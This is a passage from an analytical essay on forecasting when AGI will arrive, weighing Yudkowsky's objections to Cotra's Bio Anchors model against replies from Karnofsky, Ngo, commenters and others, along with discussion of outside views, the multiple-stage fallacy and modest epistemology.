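Yudkowsky gives the rule that "Numbers should come from numbers", and illustrates it with a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. Physicists had written papers arguing that it was safe. The speaker put the chance that the papers were mistaken at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if they were mistaken at 1 in 1,000 or more, which gives a combined chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong, but objected to using invented figures to give that worry more authority. He also pointed out that no new paper could lower the figures, since the speaker could say that it might be mistaken too.

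He thought people should instead debate the general question of whether to ban physics experiments whenever nobody can be certain that the arguments for their safety are right. He expected this framing to make them think about how often such things happen and remember more of the relevant history. This is a tacit outside view, although he doesn't use the term "outside view".

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his approach leaves a conflict unresolved. A lottery with exactly one chance in a million of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. But he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He didn't know which of these attitudes to change, so he kept both. A forecaster who has to put one number into a model can't keep both. Writing the number down prevents the forecaster from switching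 between the two attitudes, though it doesn't show which one was mistaken. Yudkowsky accepts that translating feelings into numbers can help people notice such inconsistencies.

Yudkowsky writes in the post that any numerical basis at all is likely to be better than a vague feeling, because people are terrible statisticians. Bio Anchors partly meets that standard, since some of its inputs are measured and others are judged. Yudkowsky rejected the whole model in 2021, which required the further claim that its unknown inputs spoil the rest.

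The comparison with catching a ball is also weaker for AGI. A fielder has caught thousands of balls and finds out within seconds whether each attempt worked, and psychologists treat such quick feedback as one of the main conditions for trusting an intuition. Nobody has seen AGI arrive. Yudkowsky has learned from forecasts about other technologies and from AGI forecasts that have already failed. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early, so someone who learned only from those failures would learn to distrust early dates, even a correct one.

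### Two distinctions and four kinds of forecast

Trained judgment is tacit, meaning that the forecaster hasn't written down the steps. The inside and outside views differ in the evidence they use. Trained judgment is easy to confuse with the inside view because it sits in one person's head, but the two distinctions are independent, and people have made both explicit and tacit forecasts about AI from each view.

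| | Inside view | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Bio Anchors, with a median of about 2050 | Davidson's semi-informative priors, with about 8% by 2036 |
| **Tacit** | Yudkowsky's guess that a method more efficient than today's will probably appear before about 2040 | Yudkowsky's habit of moving his timelines a little later |

Cotra's model and Davidson's belong to opposite views, but a reader can dispute either by changing a number and recalculating.

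In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky guesses that if gradient descent is still the best way to train neural networks when AGI arrives, AGI probably arrived before "say 2040(???)". Gradient descent, the method developers use now, adjusts a network's values in small steps to reduce its errors. He gives the causal reasons that researchers keep looking for more efficient methods and that three decades is long enough for large changes in a field that so many people work on. But he doesn't calculate how these reasons lead to 2040 rather than 2030 or 2055. He marks the date as uncertain, and says he knows far less about how fast knowledge accumulates than about what is possible in principle.

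His outside view is just as informal. He moves his timelines "a little further out" because events have tended to happen later than he guessed. The reference class is his own earlier guesses, but he doesn't list them, say how late the events were, or say how far he moved his timelines.

Some forecasts draw on both history and knowledge of present systems. In a passage introducing the transcript of a September 2021 group chat about AGI between Yudkowsky and invited participants, Nate Soares of MIRI put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. One of his reasons was that AI had quite plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. He took the pace of progress from history and judged the remaining distance from what he knew about present systems. He also attached a number to an informal judgment, which Yudkowsky was unwilling to do with his own. Both men work at MIRI and share much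 of their outlook, so Yudkowsky's refusal to give numbers is a personal practice rather than MIRI doctrine.

In June 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in a post called "Taboo 'Outside View'" that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". By then people were using "outside view" for deferring to experts, extending a trend, treating a claim as less likely because it sounded like science fiction, and correcting for a suspected bias. Some counted Bio Anchors as an outside view and others as an inside view. The evidence in favour of outside views comes from forecasters who used actual reference classes, such as how late somebody finished similar tasks in earlier years. It has little bearing on those other practices, but the shared name makes them seem more respectable.

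Yudkowsky, for example, habitually moves his dates later to correct for a bias, by an amount that feels right to him. If he had written down twenty past guesses and found that events took 50% longer than he expected, he could have lengthened his present guess by 50%, and someone else could have checked his list. Without a list, his correction resembles an outside view but has little of the evidence that makes outside views useful. The same is true of anyone who adds ten years because "things always take longer".

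Yudkowsky objects to Bio Anchors because it calculates a date from a quantity that nobody knows, and he would object just as much if the quantity came from a reference class. He doesn't think Cotra relied too much on causes or too little on history, and he uses both himself.

### The Uncertain Future

MIRI's own staff built an explicit model at about the time Yudkowsky was writing about catching balls, which would be odd if MIRI rejected such models on principle. According to notes from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, a group there developed a web application called The Uncertain Future mainly in the summer of 2008, and the institute announced its release in December 2009.

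*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes The Uncertain Future as an application built on "structured probabilistic models". The paper's subtitle describes a move from storytelling to probability distributions. According to The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, most writing about the future tells one specific story, although people rarely know enough to pick the right one. The application asks users about their beliefs and shows them what probabilities their answers imply for the arrival of human-level AI.

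The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* anticipates objections much like Yudkowsky's. It discusses, among other questions, whether it makes sense to speak of the probability that human-level AI is possible in principle, what goes wrong when people make probabilities up, and why anyone should estimate a timeline piece by piece. The same questions apply to Bio Anchors.

The institute therefore did not object to explicit models of AI timelines, even ones that run on invented probabilities. This is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's own view, since the notes don't list him among the developers. The Uncertain Future also showed users what their own beliefs implied, whereas Cotra published the date that her own weights gave in Bio Anchors. That comes close to the use of made-up numbers that Yudkowsky allowed in 2008, when he said they might help people notice inconsistencies in their own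 thinking.

### Ngo's demand for advance predictions

A reader can check an explicit model's arithmetic and dispute its inputs without trusting the person who built it. A tacit judgment has no steps to check, so an outsider has to ask how well the person has judged before. Ngo raised this issue with Yudkowsky in 2021, though about a theory rather than a date. Yudkowsky's expectation that capable AI will be very dangerous draws heavily on expected utility theory, according to which an agent weighs possible outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely it thinks they are. In their first exchange on the subject, Ngo asked for successful predictions that somebody had made with the theory.

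Ngo had good reason to ask, because people easily overestimate how strongly the known facts support a theory that fits them elegantly. Some very intelligent people have made this mistake. He thought almost the only reliable protection was to make predictions that could turn out false. He also expected a deep theory to provide insights in unexpected areas, as probability theory had done with, for example, the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many random quantities tend to follow a bell curve.

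Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions seem too obvious to get any credit. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and listeners dismiss this as common sense, although no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. Likewise, expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops somebody from making money in one way, they will look for another. He added that people can study only two processes of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and already know a lot about how both turned out. Those who, out of modesty, refuse to reason from these two cases will still make predictions about AGI, he said, using theories they haven't stated.

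He compared his position to being lost in a forest. He would work out which way was probably north and start walking, with less confidence than if he had a map. He also pointed out that superforecasters make well-calibrated predictions about much less clear questions, often without an explicit theory.

That last example supports Ngo's position more than Yudkowsky's. Superforecasters show that good judgment can be tacit, but people trust the ones who can't fully explain their reasoning because somebody has scored many of their earlier predictions. Outsiders need a record like that before they can recognise tacit good judgment.

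Yudkowsky gives advance predictions the same importance elsewhere. In the second conversation, Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Paul Christiano's view of AI progress over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. In the dialogue, Eliezer tells OpenPhil that anyone whose model is solid enough to produce a figure like 2050 should also have bold predictions about nearer events. OpenPhil asks why this doesn't apply to Eliezer's own implicit median. Eliezer says he has never tried to make his brain produce a median, and admits that this is no defence.

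Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind?" He added that on his view of the future he wasn't supposed to know such things except in "a rare flash of predictability". This is consistent with what he says about timing, but it gave Ngo almost no predictions to check against what happened.

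Ngo and Yudkowsky also looked for a test they could run. Ngo imagined giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. He asked whether 0.5%, 5% or 50% of people could learn to beat it that way. Yudkowsky wouldn't choose, and said the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks. Ngo then proposed testing whether a later model could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this without any ability to do science, by repeating arguments it had found on the internet. Because he doesn't trust peer review, his view also allowed for narrow AI systems that write well-reviewed scientific papers. Ngo called this position reasonable, but said it made it harder to find tests on which they would predict different results.

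Yudkowsky made one definite prediction in the first conversation. He said that nobody could get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, without the world ending. Somebody could prove him wrong by doing it safely. But the clearest evidence that he was right would be a catastrophe, so the prediction can't give anyone a reason to trust him in time to act on it.

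Yudkowsky and Ngo also had conflicting intuitions. Yudkowsky said that after making enough discoveries, people learn to anticipate which way further facts will move them. He believed that learning almost anything specific about how the first AGI uses computation would make comparisons with biology look worse. Ngo answered with a case in which specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because humans had done so by evolutionary standards. He believed it less after looking into how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, since a sharp cultural change had played a part and wouldn't recur when people trained AI. Yudkowsky pointed to other differences that favoured his side, such as the possibility of running more of an AI, but acknowledged that he didn't know how to turn them into the general argument Ngo wanted.

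Both men had thought about AI for years, and each reported that learning more had moved him in a direction the other didn't accept, so an onlooker who trusts experience still has to decide whose to trust. The same problem arises when Yudkowsky tells OpenPhil that, on his own model, its timelines "happen to be too long". He gives some reasons but withholds the distribution behind the claim and the technical ideas that partly support it, so other people have to judge it largely by his record.

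## The charge that a wrong model is worse than none

Yudkowsky's case against Bio Anchors includes an argument whose premises readers can check without relying on his record. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date of AGI depends on a quantity nobody can estimate, and that comparisons with biology don't help to estimate it. He thinks a long and careful calculation only makes this harder to notice, and concludes that a forecaster should discard the model rather than improve it.

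### Hardware, knowledge and an unknown requirement

Eliezer tells Moravec that the arrival of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI would need at each level of knowledge. If H(t) is the hardware available in year t, K(t) is what people know by then, and R(K) is the hardware required at that level of knowledge, AGI becomes possible in the first year when

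H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec had a good graph of H. He projected that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and they had passed that speed by then. But he had no graph of K and knew almost nothing about R. Eliezer compares him to someone who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose this is true, the cleverest people have an IQ of 190, and somebody calculates that destroying the Earth currently takes 200. The danger then arrives in 10 × 1.5 = 15 years. But the 200 is a guess. If the real figure is 250, the danger is 90 years away, and if it is 185, the danger is already here. People would know from the law that they had a serious and growing problem,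 but not when it would become urgent. Yudkowsky says that estimating the 200 by several other methods or listing its possible errors wouldn't repair the forecast.

An unknown requirement undermines Bio Anchors less than it undermines this example. In the simplified calculation given earlier, requiring ten times as much computation delays the date by only about two years, and even the thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors add only 23 to 33 years. Moravec makes the same defence in the dialogue, saying that an error of a factor of a thousand is only ten years of Moore's Law. Eliezer answers that K and R are missing altogether, so Moravec has no reason to think his estimate is near the centre of the possibilities.

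History gives Eliezer some support. In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 separate models. A modern engineer would expect the team to train one much larger model, but in 2006 researchers had no standard way to turn a lot more computation into better results. Anyone estimating R then would have had to guess that such a method would appear. In Moravec's day, people wrote a chess program and ran it with little or no separate training, so he had no reason to include the computation needed for training in his estimate.

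This premise affects any model that calculates a date from a hardware requirement. That includes Davidson's compute-centric model but not his semi-informative priors, which use no such requirement.

### Bounds instead of dates

In the IQ example, a ceiling would help a good deal. If somebody proved that an IQ of 210 is enough to destroy the Earth, people would know that the danger was at most 30 years away, though not when it would arrive. Karnofsky uses Bio Anchors in roughly this way, as he explains in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

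He agrees with most of the weaknesses people have pointed out to him. Bio Anchors treats TAI as the product of one enormous training run that works by trial and error, and he thinks developers will almost certainly not build it that way. He expects a mixture of narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take over more of scientific research. Researchers may also find it very hard to set up training for some tasks, however much computation they have. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out factors that people can already identify and that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky thinks it still supports some limits on reasonable opinion:

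| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds easy to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

His main reason for the 2060 figure is that developers will by then be able to afford nearly any training run Cotra could imagine them needing, and will have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He says he would be "mildly surprised" if TAI hadn't arrived by then, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% to allow for the burden of proof.

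Karnofsky sets these limits by asking himself which opinions he can make sense of, and they allow a lot of disagreement. But they exclude the view, which he thinks most people hold, that TAI by 2036 isn't worth thinking about. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says this is the view he mainly wants the report to change.

Yudkowsky also disputes the upper limit. He says Cotra's calculation gives one only if the kind of network she describes can produce human intelligence at all, which he considers "not only tentative but probably false". He mostly suspects that the exact GPT design, trained by current methods at the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky answers that he doesn't expect the exact GPT design to work either, but that something fairly close to it probably would, given decades of further invention.

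Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about how soon a new approach will replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers. Yudkowsky thinks three decades is plenty of time. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on it happening by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs and he suspects that researchers used to change approach more often because they were making less progress.

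So the ceiling depends on a factual question about neural networks, and someone could accept Yudkowsky's three-factor argument and still use Bio Anchors as a ceiling, as Karnofsky does. They would have less reason to use its median, because AGI should be about as likely to arrive before a median date as after it, and a ceiling doesn't establish that.

Yudkowsky also has trouble with the direction of the error. His OpenPhil character points out that if Cotra's route to AGI might not work at all, Eliezer can't also say that her date is predictably too late. Eliezer admits that there is "some justice to that". He separates his argument against the method, which is that biological estimates provide very little information about timing, from his claim that Cotra's dates are too late, which he draws from his own model.

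### Running the model backwards

Cotra assumed that for most anchors, better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Eliezer tests this assumption by applying it to the past. If it held then, techniques from 2017 or earlier, excluding the Transformer networks introduced that year, should have been able to match GPT-2, released in 2019, with about twice the computation. The methods of 2006 predate AlphaGo by about a decade, or three to four halvings, so they should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. Pre-deep-learning techniques should have been able to match any feat of deep learning from 2021 with about 50 times the computation.

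Yudkowsky doesn't report running any of these tests, but he expects readers not to believe the results. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only beginning to show how to train networks with more than a few layers. The OpenPhil character insists that its model fits the past very well, and when Eliezer asks how, Yudkowsky replaces the answer with a note that Eliezer can't predict it.

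In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI progress comes from computation, human research and time, and that computation has grown by many orders of magnitude while human effort has grown by only a few. He wrote that forecasts based on such inputs do "relatively OK by the standards" of technology forecasting, so it makes sense to pay the most attention to the input that has changed the most. A commenter objected that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year, so slow growth in their number doesn't imply slow growth in knowledge. Shulman replied that people can separate the two contributions by running old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, or by looking at what happened when chips stopped improving in one respect or when researchers began to use graphics processors. He thought this evidence tended to show that both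 contributed, hardware more than software.

Another commenter posted results from Hippke's chess experiments, which compared Fritz, the winner of the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. The commenter chose Stockfish 8 over later versions that use a neural network, to look only at the computation a program uses while playing. With modern software, somebody could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. With modern hardware and the old software, they could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on computation. By this measure, hardware mattered several times more than software.

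If the target is instead the level of play in 2015, software matters far more, because the old programs could hardly reach that level with any amount of hardware. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, noted that a fixed chess program needs exponentially more computation to improve its rating steadily.

The 1995 comparison favors Cotra. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, and a 50-fold reduction over 21 years means that the computation required halved about every 3.7 years, slower than she assumed for any anchor. But Yudkowsky's backtest is about whether old methods could reach a new level of performance, and on that question the chess data support him. The right comparison for TAI depends on whether the methods of 2020 could reach it with enough computation. If they could, better algorithms will reduce the computation needed, as they did for 1995-level chess, and a halving time is a sensible way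 to describe the reduction. Otherwise, a halving time doesn't apply at first, because no amount of computation would be enough until new methods are found. This is the same disagreement about neural networks that Yudkowsky and Karnofsky have over the ceiling.

Mark Xu suggested a compromise in the comments. Each algorithm improves with more computation over some range, after which the gains become small, and new algorithms mainly extend this range. Old and new methods may then perform about equally well on small computers, while progress continues smoothly because somebody always finds the next method in time. Vanessa Kosoy asked why one smooth relation between computation and performance should persist across very different algorithms. The chess figures don't settle this question, because they describe a single game with a clear score, and nobody has a rating scale for general intelligence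 on which to plot the same curve.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons is separate from the three-factor argument. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will need 20 watts too, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power. They could do that long before Moravec wrote. Yudkowsky says that if people could forecast AGI by comparing its use of resources with the brain's, they could do it with energy as well as with computation. The energy comparison looks absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and he thinks that if they learned, they would find the computation comparison just as useless.

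He also denies that several such estimates are better than one. In the example about IQ, five ways of guessing the IQ of the cleverest person and three ways of guessing the IQ needed to destroy the Earth would still leave the forecaster with "a load of nonsense". When six estimates share an error b and also have separate errors e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>6</sub>, the error of their average is

b + (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> + … + e<sub>6</sub>) / 6

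Averaging more estimates shrinks their separate errors but not the shared error b. If nothing in biology bears on what AGI will require, all of Cotra's anchors share that error. But she treats the six anchors as rival guesses about how hard the problem is, not as measurements of the same thing. They differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the result is a wide spread instead of a falsely precise average.

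Karnofsky takes the comparison with energy literally and says when he would accept it. The measure of power would have to exclude waste, and AI would have to improve steadily as it used more of that power. AI would also have to be reaching insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of consumption, and only now be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. Finally, no better measure could be available. He thinks that computation roughly meets these conditions and energy doesn't, and that there is more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation than its use of energy.

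This is a good reply to the charge that the method proves too much, because it identifies a difference between the two cases. But Karnofsky's list describes how well the two quantities have tracked ability so far, and Yudkowsky expects that relation to break when somebody finds a new method.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post argues that if evolution needed a certain amount of computation to produce intelligence, engineers probably won't need more, because they can plan and evolution can't. This argument doesn't require evolution and engineering to work alike. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he calls the evolutionary estimate an obvious overestimate. An overestimate is useful as an upper bound, but this one is too high to be much help to anyone planning for the next twenty years.

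A little direct evidence also bears on comparisons between nature and engineering. In December 2025, biological anchors found a defender in Yudkowsky's discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The participant, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI when Open Philanthropy was funding it, said that people had tried this style of reasoning where they already knew the answer and it "kinda sorta works". The idea is that natural and artificial devices differ in efficiency by about the same factor in many fields. He admitted that the written support was an eight-page document, and that he couldn't confidently repeat its method because he wasn't sure how the measures had been chosen. He would believe the idea much more if somebody fixed the measures in advance, added more devices, checked whether the gap was similar in 1950 and 2000, and explained why it should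 be constant.

Near the end of the dialogue, Eliezer suggests that people who insist on using biology could do it better by treating evolution's total computation and a single brain's computation as two ends of a scale. In 1960, the most efficient known way to make AGI on an unlimited computer might have been to rerun evolution. By 2020, training by gradient descent had moved the computation required about ten orders of magnitude towards that of running one brain, and he expects it to keep moving that way. He calls this "nothing but a clever argument" for people whose errors he can't all correct. He doesn't think it gives good dates, though it does at least account for changing knowledge.

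The comparison with 20 watts applies only to forecasts that start from biology. A forecaster who estimated R only from experiments on AI systems would avoid it but would still have to answer the three-factor argument.

### Adjustable parameters

When OpenPhil explains that its model allows for better algorithms, Eliezer says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let it arrive at exactly thirty years. He is accusing the modellers of adjusting uncertain numbers, perhaps without noticing, until the result sounded respectable.

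The model gave Cotra room to do this, as the gap between her conservative and aggressive results shows. At about the same time, Daniel Kokotajlo went through her spreadsheet, changed each number to what he considered more accurate, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky later asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe and said that intuition was still central to his own forecasts.

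Yudkowsky's evidence that Cotra adjusted her numbers is that her forecast matches Platt's Law, the joke that AI is always thirty years away. Karnofsky doubts that past forecasts follow the law closely, and expects that a line fitted to them would have predicted a longer wait than Cotra's. A commenter on his post fitted one and got a wait of more than thirty years. When the commenter left out every forecast for a date after 2100, which he called a very arbitrary choice, the forecasts fit Platt's Law better and the median was 25 years ahead. Because the fit depends on which forecasts one leaves out, Cotra's match with the law can't show that she adjusted her numbers.

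Any explicit model with uncertain inputs is open to this charge. So is trained judgment, since a forecaster can settle on a respectable date without leaving any record of the reasoning. A fairer test would be to fix the rules for choosing inputs, apply them using only what people knew in, say, 2000 and 2010, and see whether the forecast date stayed the same or was always thirty years away. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character OpenPhil claims that the report tries something like this and gets about 2050 each time. The character Eliezer is unimpressed, because people can always find some trend that fits past events in hindsight.

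### Multiplying many steps

A forecaster can also get a misleading number from inputs that each look reasonable. In 2016, Yudkowsky named one way of doing this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The forecaster splits an event into steps that all seem necessary, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them. People seldom call any step 95% likely, so adding steps drives the product down. They may also forget that later steps usually become more likely if the early ones happen, or overlook ways for the event to happen without one of the steps.

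Suppose that an event requires six steps, and that there is an even chance of living in a favourable world, where each step succeeds 95% of the time, or an unfavourable one, where each succeeds 25% of the time. Considered alone, every step has a 60% chance. Multiplying gives 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or about 4.7%. The true probability is

½ × 0.95<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.25<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.37

which is nearly eight times as high. The mistake is to keep using 60% after the first step. If that step succeeds, the favourable world becomes more likely, and the chance of success at the second step rises to about 80%. Later steps should get higher figures still.

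In the 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky criticizes Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Carlsmith split the case for such a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, from the feasibility of building the relevant systems to the final catastrophe. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Yudkowsky calls this "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy".

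Carlsmith's format answers part of the charge, because he states each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, which makes it correct to multiply them. Yudkowsky worries that people don't really imagine themselves in a world where the earlier steps have happened, and the format can't ensure that they do. But it does let a critic say which figure is too low. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 60% brings the product to nearly 12%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his own estimate had risen above 10%, so his first calculation hadn't stopped him from changing his mind.

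The fallacy is a danger for any forecast that multiplies many steps, whether or not they are written down, but it barely applies to Bio Anchors. Cotra takes a weighted average over rival ideas of what TAI requires, so splitting one idea into two similar ones wouldn't lower her total. Her model would be more vulnerable if she had also multiplied by the chances that suitable data exist, that testing succeeds and that regulators allow the system. She accounted for these factors by judgment instead, which avoids multiplying many probabilities but means nobody can check how much she allowed for each.

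### Authority and anchoring

Eliezer doesn't give OpenPhil credit for admitting that its estimate could be wrong. He expects a long report full of alternative calculations to impress readers and carry more authority than a single rough estimate would. He says the researchers listed so many uncertainties that they should have started again. He would discard even a carefully qualified median, because it would still influence readers and he thinks a worthless number should have no influence at all.

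By 2025, he was making the complaint with a story about a sinking ship. A passenger is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats when a man in a more expensive suit announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink within a week. That estimate would alarm passengers who had thought they were safe, but those who were beginning to move may sit down again. Another participant replied that Open Philanthropy was also one of the main groups acting on the possibility that the ship would sink sooner, which makes the man in the suit a poor comparison for it.

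Karnofsky had already called Yudkowsky's portrait of a "Very Serious" report misleading. Open Philanthropy left the report as a set of Google documents and never pushed people to treat it as an impressive publication. That answers a charge about how the organisation presented the report, but readers may still have given a long draft a good deal of authority without any encouragement from its author.

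The larger difficulty for Yudkowsky is that readers who reject the model still need something to guide their plans. He wants them to say "I don't know", but he concedes that plans imply probabilities, so the model's influence has to be compared with that of whatever would guide them otherwise. Bio Anchors will move a reader who thinks AGI is too remote to consider towards earlier dates, which can help, but it may move a reader with good reasons to expect AGI within ten years towards later ones, which can do harm.

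This objection applies to any forecast that looks authoritative, whether or not it comes from a model. A famous person's confident guess can also anchor readers, and it gives them fewer stated assumptions to dispute. Yudkowsky offers no measurements of how strongly Bio Anchors influenced its readers, so his claim that it did more harm than having no model is a guess.

### The best of several weak arguments

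The participant who defended biological anchors in the 2025 discussion called them "the worst form of timelines prediction", except for all the others tried. He agreed that the argument was "kind of crazy" in some absolute sense. Somebody then asked him whether it is a mistake to change one's beliefs or spend a lot because of such an argument, even if it is the best available.

The questioner thought it usually is. An argument for AGI in 2050 should move people towards that date only to the extent that they would be more likely to encounter it if the date were right. In terms of probability, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

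P(argument appears | AGI in 2050) / P(argument appears | AGI in some other year)

A really good argument for AGI arriving in 2050 would be hard to construct if that date were wrong, so its likelihood ratio would be high. But people can produce crazy arguments for any year, so the likelihood ratio of a crazy argument is close to 1, and it should change a forecast very little. A hypothesis can be the most detailed one anybody has written down and still be very unlikely, so being clearer than its rivals doesn't help it much.

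The defender accepted this reasoning for arguments that are crazy in that sense, but said he had used the word loosely. He gave Bio Anchors a medium probability of being a generally good framework, though he expected many of its details to change. He also thought it was more informative than asking how close AGI feels. He added that someone who starts with almost no opinion may reasonably change it a lot because of one error-prone argument, if that argument has some connection to reality. Before 2020, he said, most people acted as if AGI were far away, and there were few decent arguments on the subject. He therefore thought Open Philanthropy was right to put a lot of effort into the possibility that AGI would arrive within two decades.

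Both of them make the answer depend on how closely the argument is tied to reality, which is what Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree about. But the defender also named some mistakes that people can avoid without settling that question: adopting the model's distribution as their own, no longer looking for other arguments, and doing things that would be very harmful if a nearby possibility to which the model assigns a low probability turned out to be true. A funder who read "2050" and cancelled every project that could be useful only before 2036 would be making the last mistake even if Cotra's model were correct, because it gives TAI a substantial chance of arriving by then.

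## Modest epistemology and the demand to defer

Near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky describes recently meeting someone from the effective altruism movement who was puzzled, even offended, that he wasn't moving his timelines towards Open Philanthropy's. On this view, anyone who isn't certain of his own dates should move them somewhat towards Open Philanthropy's, even if he has considered its argument and rejected it.

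Yudkowsky had argued against this attitude in a short 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. He calls it *modest epistemology*, the view that people should give their own reasoning little weight relative to other people's. He thinks it leads people to distrust their own explanations of how things work, fall back on what usually happens in similar cases, and drift towards the opinions of those around them.

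### Distrust of one's own explanations

Yudkowsky accepts that outside views often work. In *Blind Empiricism* (2017), a chapter of the book, he describes a 2002 study in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked some people to plan their Christmas shopping in detail and asked others only when they would finish. The planners expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so planning in detail had made the forecasts worse.

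Yudkowsky believes people carry this lesson too far. One of his examples is the founder of a company whose product he disguises as "Snowshoes". The founder assumed his company wouldn't grow larger than the average one in a related industry, "Flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products quite differently, and asked how many owners of existing snowshoes would be better off with the new kind. The founder thought this was too close to fantasy. An industry average doesn't show how the company could grow or what stood in its way, and Yudkowsky says he wanted the founder to work those out, not to be more confident.

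Yudkowsky warns that he is being unfair to the people in these stories, and some readers took their side. Peter McCluskey, who thought he recognised another founder in the chapter, wrote that showing users an early version protects a company from overconfidence about how well it can model them. Sarah Constantin observed that people who say they don't want a model sometimes want to keep it tacit, because "formalizing it will make it oversimplified and worse". Yudkowsky gives much the same reason for not putting numbers on his own timelines, so a refusal to write down a model can come from confidence as well as modesty.

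Yudkowsky thinks outside views beat inside views when the cases have similar causes, as one person's Christmases do. When a case is new, he says, people play "reference class tennis", with each side insisting on the past cases that favour it. McCluskey (2017), in his review of *Inadequate Equilibria*, thinks Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard" here. He cites Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters. Tetlock holds that nothing is completely unique, and that good forecasters search creatively for comparisons even when an event seems unique. They then balance the outside view against the inside view, whereas Yudkowsky tends to treat the two as rivals. McCluskey adds that Tetlock probably knows more about this than Yudkowsky does. This is itself an argument from modest epistemology, but a reasonable one, since Tetlock has scored a great many forecasts.

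### The hero license

Yudkowsky gives his fullest picture of someone retreating to a reference class in *Hero Licensing* (2017), another invented dialogue, which he published as a supplement to the book. It takes place in 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction. A masked visitor from 2014 describes its future success, which includes having more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on the largest fan fiction site. The Eliezer of 2010 says he would have given about a 10% chance to an outcome at least that good. A character called Pat Modesto thinks 0.1% would be extremely generous.

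Pat reasons by elimination. Perhaps 5,000 of the stories are serious competition, and Eliezer might be in the best tenth of those, so he has one chance in 500. Pat halves this to allow for better stories on other sites. Eliezer finds his figure by asking himself which bets he would take. He would happily bet on success at odds of 20 to 1 but would be nervous at 4 to 1, so he takes the geometric mean, about 9 to 1 against. He had been wondering whether he could stay enthusiastic, write fast enough, and get the story in his head onto the page, and hadn't thought about any of Pat's factors.

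Eliezer calls Pat's questions "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks Pat is really asking whether Eliezer has enough standing to try something so ambitious. He also thinks people can make almost any plan sound hopeless by choosing a reference class full of failures. Pat replies that the method makes events sound improbable only if they aren't going to happen.

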